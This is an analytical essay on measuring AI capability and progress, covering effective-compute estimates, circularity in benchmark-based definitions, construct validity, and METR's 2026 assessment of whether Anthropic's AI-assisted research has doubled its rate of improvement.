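The estimate of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They modified the scaling formula so that the value of each parameter and each training token grows at a constant yearly rate, then fitted it to the models' losses on standard texts. The two gains multiply, so if the value of a parameter doubled every 21 months and that of a token every 14, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. Their central estimate is also 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence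 interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This equals growth of about 2.7 times a year and covers only pre-training. The method assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that this assumption is false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues got 6 from the capability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that

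capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because each family used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The answer is very sensitive to k, which rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies growth of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20. If extra compute helps less, better methods have to explain more of the progress.

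The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their Artificial Analysis score and tracked the least compute that had reached each level. On a weighted average of the trends, the compute needed fell 57-fold per year, which he rounds to 60. The median was 16, and his overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. The highest rate partly reflects release dates rather than improved methods, because Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, reached that level about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used much less.

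Scher also points out that his figure measures *catch-up* rather than effective compute. Catch-up is how quickly developers can repeat an existing achievement with less compute, which they can do by distilling the model that got there first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But a developer who can do this can't necessarily use the original's full training compute to build a far better model, which is what high effective compute is supposed to mean. Scher's data also include reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute at inference.

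The three estimates therefore cover different years, stages of training and tests. Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, but one is based on pre-training, another on the prices of AI services, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. A regulator couldn't base a precise legal limit on any of these numbers.

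### Why a single multiplier isn't enough

Better data wouldn't solve the problem if efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether they do by training small models of two designs, the *transformer*, which nearly all current language models use, and the *LSTM*, which was common before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

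Most later improvements were modest and saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain together, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. But the difference between the two targets is direct evidence, and is enough to cast doubt on a universal multiplier.

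Suppose a new method makes a run of 10²² FLOP as effective as a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP with the old method, and a run of 10²⁵ as effective as one of 3 × 10²⁶. A regulator who adjusts for the new method by multiplying both runs' compute by 10 will rate the small run about three times too high and the large one three times too low. Estimates of how fast methods improve each year are also unreliable, because developers' runs grew as the methods improved. Some of what looks like yearly progress in methods may come from using a few good methods at larger scales, and that progress would slow down if the runs stopped growing.

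Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential when measured against one old method and be zero against another. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a reference method as well as a reference date.

Effective compute also has to be measured relative to a task. If Alder's new training data let it match its old coding score with a tenth of the compute, and its old translation score with half, then its next 10²⁵ FLOP run has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP for coding and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for translation. Averaging the two requires choosing weights, which is the same problem composite indices have.

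Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to avoid forecasting a rate. Regulators would keep the threshold in physical FLOP and lower it whenever a model reached a set level on a broad group of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This is an improvement because it uses observed savings, but someone still has to choose the tests and the level.

### Anthropic's scaling policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A training run with twice the physical compute and twice the efficiency would meet that threshold. Anthropic estimated effective compute from trends in performance, such as the loss on a set of test texts, so using it as a stand-in for capability could be criticized as circular.

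The policy also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of such improvements. Epoch AI notes that the policy's figure for post-training efficiency gains, threefold a year, is an informal estimate given without reasoning. At that rate, six months of post-training improvements would raise effective compute by a factor of only about 1.7, so a model improved only by post-training would reach the six-month limit long before the fourfold trigger.

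In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to center on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Anthropic uses the reports to assess its models' capabilities and the risks they pose, and the roadmaps to set out its plans for safeguards.

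## When a definition of capability is circular

Evaluators can't compare a benchmark score with capability itself, so they may be tempted to define capability as whatever benchmarks measure. Psychologists have defined intelligence in the same way. Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923).

Boring meant this seemingly empty definition only as a starting point. He knew that the everyday word means much more, and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical one. He also had findings that could have turned out differently. People who take a test twice get similar scores, and a different test ranks them in nearly the same order. If the second test had ranked them at random, there would have been little reason to think that the two tests had anything in common. Boring proposed to extend the definition by finding which other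 abilities correlate with test scores. Until then, he warned, people shouldn't read too much into a score. Some competent army surgeons had done badly on the tests, but nobody questioned the surgeons' value to the army.

A circular definition may therefore do no harm, depending on how people use it.

### Claims that are true by wording

Suppose Alder's sales department argues as follows:

1. A model's capability is its score on the Alder Benchmark.
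2. The new model scored 80 per cent and the old one scored 60.
3. So the new model is more capable.
4. Customers should give their work to the more capable model.
5. So customers should give their work to the new model.

The argument is harmless through step 3, which only restates step 2. Step 4 is plausible only if "capable" has its ordinary meaning, so the conclusion doesn't follow and the circularity becomes vicious. Alder could give its score a separate name, as Bridgman would have wanted, or follow Boring and check whether the score predicts success at customers' work.

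Laws can also make claims true by definition. New York and Illinois define a frontier model by its training compute, so the fact that every frontier model used a lot of compute is not evidence that compute makes models dangerous. Unlike a definition, the European threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut with evidence.

### How physicists chose between thermometers

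Early users of thermometers faced a harder version of the problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang traces through the history of physics in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They had to infer temperature from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury, and for that they needed a law for how mercury expands as it gets hotter. To test that law, they needed to compare the height of the mercury with the temperature, which they could measure only with a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that depends on a law.

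The problem mattered because different liquids gave different readings. Makers marked each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into 100 equal parts. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce Chang's comparison of three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

One response was to say that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature. Another was to pick a standard by convention, perhaps whichever made the laws of heat simplest. But anyone who thought temperature was a real property had to find out which thermometer was right. One possible test was to mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and see which thermometer read 50. This test assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and nobody could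 check that without a thermometer.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. An object can't have two temperatures at once, so the disagreement counted against mercury, and Regnault could see this without knowing the true temperature. He hadn't proved that air thermometers were right, because they could all have shared the same error. He also compared them only up to about 340°C, according to the notes from NYU.

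Agreement between different kinds of instruments is better evidence, because instruments that rely on different assumptions are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his estimates in degrees Fahrenheit were too high. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. In Chang's view, each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

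This history suggests that a circular definition is harmless if the data could contradict it and the quantity can also be measured in a way that doesn't rely on the same assumptions. Alder's sales argument meets neither condition. Capability is defined as the score, so no result could show that the two differ, and the definition rules out measuring capability any other way.

A loop that passes the test can even improve a measurement. In 1854, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal engine would take in at one and give out at the other. Nobody could build such an engine, so he proposed using gas thermometers and correcting their readings for the difference between real gases and an ideal one. Measuring the correction required a thermometer, but this matters little if the correction is small. Suppose the correction is one degree and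 the uncorrected thermometer measures it with an error of 1 per cent. The correction is then wrong by a hundredth of a degree, and a physicist can use the corrected thermometer to measure the correction again.

### Ability and difficulty estimated from each other

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on a loop with only two premises:

1. A capable model is one that succeeds on difficult benchmarks.
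2. A difficult benchmark is one on which only capable models succeed.

The software estimates abilities and difficulties together, much as a pupil solves two equations with two unknowns, so it doesn't have to know either one first. The estimates can also fail to fit the scores. Suppose two benchmarks are equally steep. Alder's model scores 73 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one, and Birch's model scores 88 per cent on the easy one. The index's formula then predicts that Birch's model will score 50 per cent on the hard one. If it scores 10 per cent, no choice of abilities and difficulties fits all four scores.

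The real index also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which gives it more freedom to fit the data. But the first version adjusted only 253 numbers to fit 1,324 scores. There was one number for each model and two for each benchmark, less two for the arbitrary zero and unit. Many scores could have failed to fit, and some did, including those of several Claude models. So the circularity isn't vicious, although, as explained earlier, no score could show that the spacing of the scale is wrong.

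A more practical weakness is that each model's result depends on the other models in the pool. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach works for people because human populations change slowly. New AI models arrive all the time, and the paper cites two earlier analyses, done a few months apart, that found different underlying factors.

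Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, would start by checking whether models can be put in order at all. If Alder's model is at least as capable as Birch's, and Birch's is at least as capable as Cedar's, then Alder's should be at least as capable as Cedar's. This can fail. Suppose researchers call one model more capable than another if it does better on most of these three benchmarks:

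| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Mathematics | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
| Vision | Cedar | Alder | Birch |

Alder beats Birch on two of the three, Birch beats Cedar on two, and Cedar beats Alder on two. Giving each model a single score can't represent these results, because Alder's score would have to be higher than Birch's, Birch's higher than Cedar's, and Cedar's higher than Alder's. A composite index would still give each model a single score, so it would hide the cycle.

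Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments. It divides AI systems into layers and matches each layer to a kind of measurement. Researchers can use the standards of physics for chips and electricity, but they need methods closer to psychological testing for behaviour. Perrier also holds that what counts as capability depends on the measuring operations people choose. This view is close to Bridgman's original position, but someone who rejects it could still use the check on ordering.

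### Effective compute as an explanation

Effective compute expresses better training methods as extra computation. It becomes circular in an argument like this:

1. Alder trained its new model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old methods would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ to match it.
2. So the new model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. The new model is so capable because its effective compute is so high.

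Step 2 is a harmless conversion, like giving a distance in hours of driving. Step 3 is circular because it uses effective compute to explain the model's performance, when effective compute was itself calculated from that performance. If the model had turned out twice as good, or half as good, the same calculation would have given a different effective compute, and the explanation would have seemed to work just as well.

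Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring the gain from better methods in some training runs and using it to predict the result of a different one. Alder could estimate the benefit of each new method in small runs, use the estimates to predict the loss of a large run, and then check the prediction. Errors can be informative. For example, the prediction will be too optimistic if Alder multiplies the separate gains and the improvements overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

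Anthropic's first scaling policy avoided this vicious circle because the company used effective compute only to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. The tests could still find a dangerous capability or fail to find one. The reasoning would have been circular if Anthropic had treated a low estimate of effective compute as evidence that a model was safe and skipped the tests.

### Benchmarks that current models fail

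People who build a new benchmark often want questions that current models can't answer, because a test that every model passes can't show which is best. The trouble starts when someone draws conclusions from the first scores:

1. The builders removed every question that the current models answered correctly.
2. The current models therefore score close to zero.
3. So they lack the ability that the benchmark is named after.
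4. Next year's models score much higher, so that ability has grown rapidly.

Step 3 is viciously circular, because the filter guaranteed the low score. Step 4 may be true, but the filter exaggerates the growth. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. Alder's model always solves 600, never solves 300, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 100. The builders run it once and keep the 350 questions it fails. If they run the same model again, it will solve about 25 of them, raising its score from zero to about 7 per cent without any change in the model.

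Keeping only the questions that one company's model failed can distort comparisons between companies more. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each solve 600 of the 1,000 questions, with 400 solved by both. If the builders keep only the 400 that Alder's model failed, Birch's model solves 200 of them and scores 50 per cent, while Alder's scores zero, although the two models scored the same on the original questions.

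Later results can contradict the claim of rapid growth, because next year's models might fail the same questions. But a sound estimate of how much models have improved requires a measure of difficulty that isn't based on which questions the models being compared failed.

### Rating tasks without looking at the results

Zhou and colleagues provide such a measure with 18 *rubrics*, sets of instructions for rating how much of a particular ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

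GPT-4o, a language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the ratings five people reached after discussion, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The ratings don't depend on which models answered the questions correctly.

The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. For each ability, they used only the questions that didn't demand any other ability at a higher level, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. The calculation uses only that model's results, so testing another model doesn't change it.

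Adding hard questions to a benchmark also has little effect on a model's measured ability. Llama answered 62 per cent of the science questions correctly. If the builders had included the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, its score would have fallen below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level of difficulty, and therefore its ability of 4.3, would have stayed the same.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their ratings by training a program to predict from them whether a model would answer a question correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the higher chance to the right one about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This fell to 81 per cent for tasks left out of the program's training and 75 per cent for whole benchmarks left out. A language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the text of the questions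 did equally well on familiar tasks, but it reached 79 per cent on new tasks and did much worse than the first program on new benchmarks.

This is a second way to measure difficulty, though not a perfectly independent one. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might partly reflect what is difficult for GPT-4o in particular. Its results were the easiest to predict, but this was also true with the two rival methods, which didn't use its ratings, so it isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o's role as rater skewed the predictions.

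The benchmarks also need harder questions. The strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, answered 84 per cent correctly, and the best models often succeeded at level 5. Current models would leave even less room to measure the top of the scale. But people can rate new questions on the same rubrics without ranking all the old models again. *Scales++ (2025)* reuses 16 of the rubrics to choose smaller sets of test questions.

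The ratings also show when a benchmark doesn't match its label. One set of questions from a civil service examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also depends heavily on many other abilities. A model could get a low score for reasoning because it lacks knowledge.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a researcher has to show before claiming that a test measures reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

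| Account | A benchmark is a valid measure of reasoning if |
|---|---|
| Nomological: Cronbach and Meehl (1955) | its scores relate to scores for other abilities as a theory of reasoning predicts |
| Inferential: Messick (1989), later Kane | evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from its scores |
| Causal: Borsboom (2004) | reasoning ability exists in the models and differences in it cause the differences in scores |

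Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's causal account is too restrictive. Researchers who study the internals of language models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning as a whole. Under the causal account, they might have to stop saying that benchmarks measure capabilities at all. Freiesleben objects that the language of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

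The inferential account avoids the question of what exists inside a model. A company that uses a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms would need evidence that models with higher scores fill them in better. But this account does little to define "reasoning", and Kane accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

Freiesleben therefore prefers the nomological account, named after the Greek word for law. On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. He would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and proceed in four steps:

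1. Write down the network before building any test. It should say which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. If two teams build such a benchmark independently, their scores should agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check the predicted relations. Reasoning should rise with working memory, for instance, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
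4. If the results conflict with the network, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

Borsboom objected that few psychological terms can be defined precisely in this way. Freiesleben replies that psychologists can't easily give the same people hundreds of tests, whereas researchers can do that with a language model. This seems a good answer to the practical difficulty. The account also has an advantage over a definition like Alder's, since each relation it predicts is another way for the claim to fail.

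The last step is the weak point. Some studies have found that language models do very well on reasoning and badly on working memory, which conflicts with the human theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only begun to develop proper methods for validating them. That is reasonable in a particular case, but as a fixed policy it would be circular, because researchers would trust benchmarks that agreed with the theory and then cite them as support for it. They could guard against this by announcing beforehand which results would make them revise the theory. There is already some reason to expect revisions, since the benchmark results that Ilić and Gignac studied also fitted the theory poorly. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may have a different place among the abilities of language models than among those of people.

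### When two measures may share an error

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both seem to show that AI progress sped up in 2024. Lewis, who doubts that any current scale is right for capability, suggests that they may agree because the choice of tests introduced the same error into both.

His suspicion about the index concerns the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards. Many of these tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models released in the same period. By his calculation, the newer benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. The index's formula can account for differences in sharpness if its assumption of a common curve holds, but it can't correct for changes in the skills being tested.

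As METR's tasks get harder, they change in a similar way. The easiest quarter are mostly very short, single steps, and most of the rest are longer pieces of software work. Lewis found that the trend bends upwards at about the point where the best models move from one group to the other. A longer task could separate models more sharply because it consists of many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right rises from 12 to 36 per cent.

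Lewis also changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed. Its horizon fell by about a quarter, although a better record should have lengthened it. This is probably because METR fits one curve to both groups of tasks. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length. This is good evidence that the mixture of tasks can distort individual horizons, but it doesn't show that the mixture caused the 2024 bend.

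The case that the index produced the acceleration is also incomplete. WeirdML, which separates models less sharply than most benchmarks, showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation would predict, but it is only one benchmark, and he describes his evidence as far from conclusive. Reasoning models may really have sped up progress at the same time as researchers began to use tests that suited them, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the dates alone. An artefact of this kind would also explain a bend at the changeover better than the steady rise on either side of it.

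The two measures still confirm each other on some points. They rank models in broadly similar order, and a large difference would have been a serious problem for both. Their agreement about the bend is weaker evidence, because both sets of tests became better at telling models apart at roughly the time the bend appeared, and that shared change could have produced the agreement.

A fairer check would be to give models from before and after 2024 the same questions, with difficulty rated by rubrics instead of by which models fail. The questions would have to range from very easy to very hard so that the old models don't fail nearly all of them and the new models don't pass nearly all of them. If ability on those questions also rose faster from 2024, Lewis's explanation would become much less likely. If it rose at a constant rate, the bend probably came from the tests.

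## Whether a composite or derived quantity can be the primary measure

An index is defined from the test scores that go into it, so it can't be a primary measure in the strict sense. It can still be one in the decision sense if a company or government bases a decision on it. Anthropic has come close to doing this. Its safety policy imposes duties on the company if its own research speeds up by a certain amount, and the main public evidence about that speed-up is a ratio calculated from a composite index.

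### Why anyone would rely on an index

A single benchmark becomes less useful for measuring progress as scores approach 100 per cent. Suppose Alder's models gain ten ECI points every year, and Alder reports its progress on one benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. Its scores in four successive years are 27, 73, 95 and 99 per cent. The yearly gain shrinks from 46 percentage points to 22 and then to 4, so Alder's progress seems to be stopping, although its pace on the index never changed. Comparing one year's progress with another's therefore requires linking the easy tests to the hard ones.

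People in other fields also base serious decisions on derived quantities. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and seldom measure the rate directly. They use the estimate to set drug doses and to decide who can join a transplant waiting list. They have good reason to trust it, because researchers have compared such estimates with direct measurements, made by injecting a tracer and timing how quickly the kidneys remove it.

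Even so, the choice of formula matters. One formula that many American hospitals used until 2021 multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. This raised a result of 18 to 20.9, which was above the limit of 20 for starting to build up time on the waiting list.

AI indices have no equivalent of the tracer. People choose the benchmarks and so influence the weights, they change the mix as old tests stop being useful, and no benchmark result can show that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. A company that calculates its own index may also add tests in the subjects it has just been working on, even without intending to mislead anyone, because those are the subjects for which it has good new tests.

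These objections don't rule out an index, but whoever bases a decision on one should meet five conditions:

1. The procedure and its ingredients are public, so that other people can repeat the calculation.
2. The unit means the same thing at every date that people compare.
3. The result comes with its uncertainty, and the decision rule covers the case where the threshold lies inside the interval.
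4. A measure that doesn't share the index's assumptions points the same way.
5. The conclusion survives other reasonable choices of data and method.

Epoch AI's work on the 2024 acceleration shows how to test the last of these. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checks whether this finding depends on how the researchers prepared the data. They tried four ways and fitted eight kinds of curve to each resulting dataset, including a straight line, which would mean no acceleration.

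Epoch AI measures progress in four ways and reports that its high-level conclusions hold for all of them. The first uses every model that beat all earlier ones when it was released, and the second uses only the main numbered releases of three companies. The third carries the best score forward each day until a better model appears. The fourth draws a sloping line between record-setting models, because a company can otherwise seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

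Independent confirmation is weaker. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in METR's time horizon, but it was 40 per cent and came in October 2024. Both measures show that progress sped up that year, but by different amounts, and changes in the tests may have affected both.

### What Anthropic's threshold says

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. The worry is that each generation of models will arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe.

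"Two years of progress in one" could mean at least two things. It could mean that some measure of capability rose as much in the past year as in two earlier years. Or it could mean that Anthropic would have needed two years to reach the same models without help from AI.

The second meaning is closer to the wording because it counts only the speed-up that AI causes. It also avoids the problem of unequal steps, since both histories end with the same models and we need to compare only the times taken, not the amounts of progress. But nobody can observe the year without AI, so evaluators measure the change in the rate and then argue about how much of it AI caused.

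### How a ratio of slopes becomes a speed-up

Anthropic measures its models' rate of improvement with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. This lets Anthropic place unreleased models on the scale and use tests that other companies could not prepare their models for. But few results link the internal data to the public data, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less certain. An error that shifted all of Anthropic's models up or down by the same amount would not affect their measured rate of improvement.

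An analyst calculates a speed-up by fitting one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives a hypothetical example in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the rate has doubled. Multiplying every score by three would change the slopes to 45 and 90, but the ratio would still be 2.

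Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ratio between one year's gain and the next. Suppose Alder's models gain ten AECI points every year. On the strength scale described earlier, which fits equally well and doubles every ten points, they go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so each year's gain is twice the year before. Alder would then meet a test of "twice the previous rate" every year, even though its yearly gain on the AECI stayed the same. A ratio of 2 on the AECI therefore means two years of progress in one only if we accept that AECI points are equal steps.

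Analysts can also convert a single model's lead over the trend into time. If the trend rises 13.6 points a year and a model such as Claude Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, the model is 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years ahead, or about five months. This lead does not by itself mean that progress has sped up, because if every later model is also 5.8 points above the old trend, the rate is still 13.6 points a year.

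Even the lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and that width of almost 7 points equals about six months of progress at 13.6 points a year. Errors in the scores affect the estimated pace of progress more when less time separates the models. One reading of the AECI, in Benjamin Todd's newsletter, is that Mythos made about six months of progress in only 2.2 months, which is 2.7 times the usual pace. Six months of progress is 6.8 points at the same yearly rate. If the true gain was 3 points smaller, the pace was only about 1.5 times the usual one.

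### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR examined the speed-up from inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

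In the assessment, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

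Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and that it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Thomas notes that the choice of method changes the result more than the confidence interval suggests.

| METR's estimate | Ratio of new rate to old | One year at the new rate equals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 13 months at the old rate |
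| All developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Main analysis, lower end | 1.5 | 18 months |
| Main analysis, central | 1.9 | 23 months |
| Main analysis, upper end | 2.8 | 34 months |
| Highest across analysis choices | 2.9 | 35 months |

Every central estimate of the ratio is above 1, though one only barely, so the claim that Anthropic has sped up holds under all the choices that METR tried. The claim that its pace has doubled does not hold under all of them. The AECI therefore seems good enough to be the primary measure of whether progress is speeding up, but it can't settle whether the ratio has reached 2.

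METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio divides the new rate by the old one, so if the old rate was really 36 per cent higher than in Anthropic's data, the 1.9 falls to 1.4. But if other developers inflated their earlier scores by practising for the tests, the 1.4 is misleading. An outsider could help to decide between these explanations by testing old models from several companies on unseen questions.

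The choice of models also affects the measured speed-up. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three of these models and that their training finished between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz observes on the blog thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same.

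An analyst who mixes released and unreleased models also has to date them all in the same way. Suppose Alder finishes a model every twelve months, each 12 points better than the last, and releases each one four months later. If the analyst plots the older models at their release dates and the newest at the end of its training, the last two models appear only eight months apart. The rate of improvement then appears to rise by a factor of 1.5, from 12 points a year to 18, although the actual rate hasn't changed.

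The unit can change if the reference period does. METR's overall judgement compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of which came after the industry-wide acceleration that Epoch AI found. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A policy could fix the reference period or let it move forward, and the two choices soon give different answers. Suppose the index rises by 12 points a year for two years and then by 24 points a year for two more. In the fourth year the rate is twice the original one, but only 1.33 times the average of the previous two years. Anthropic also updated this threshold, along with the one for novel weapons, in its August Risk Report.

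### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but that, according to METR, these can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

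Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on that guess. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, which is less than two years of progress in one. The overall ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the rate, and that is well inside METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. There is less reason to agree with her if only the part of the increase caused by AI counts.

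METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This may be an overestimate, because the AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check. It may also be an underestimate, because some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact. The researchers disagreed among themselves. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

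### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

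METR seems right about this. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, but 1.97 and 2 differ by only 1.5 per cent, and no measurement in this field is that precise. Readers who saw "not yet" would have assumed a comfortable margin.

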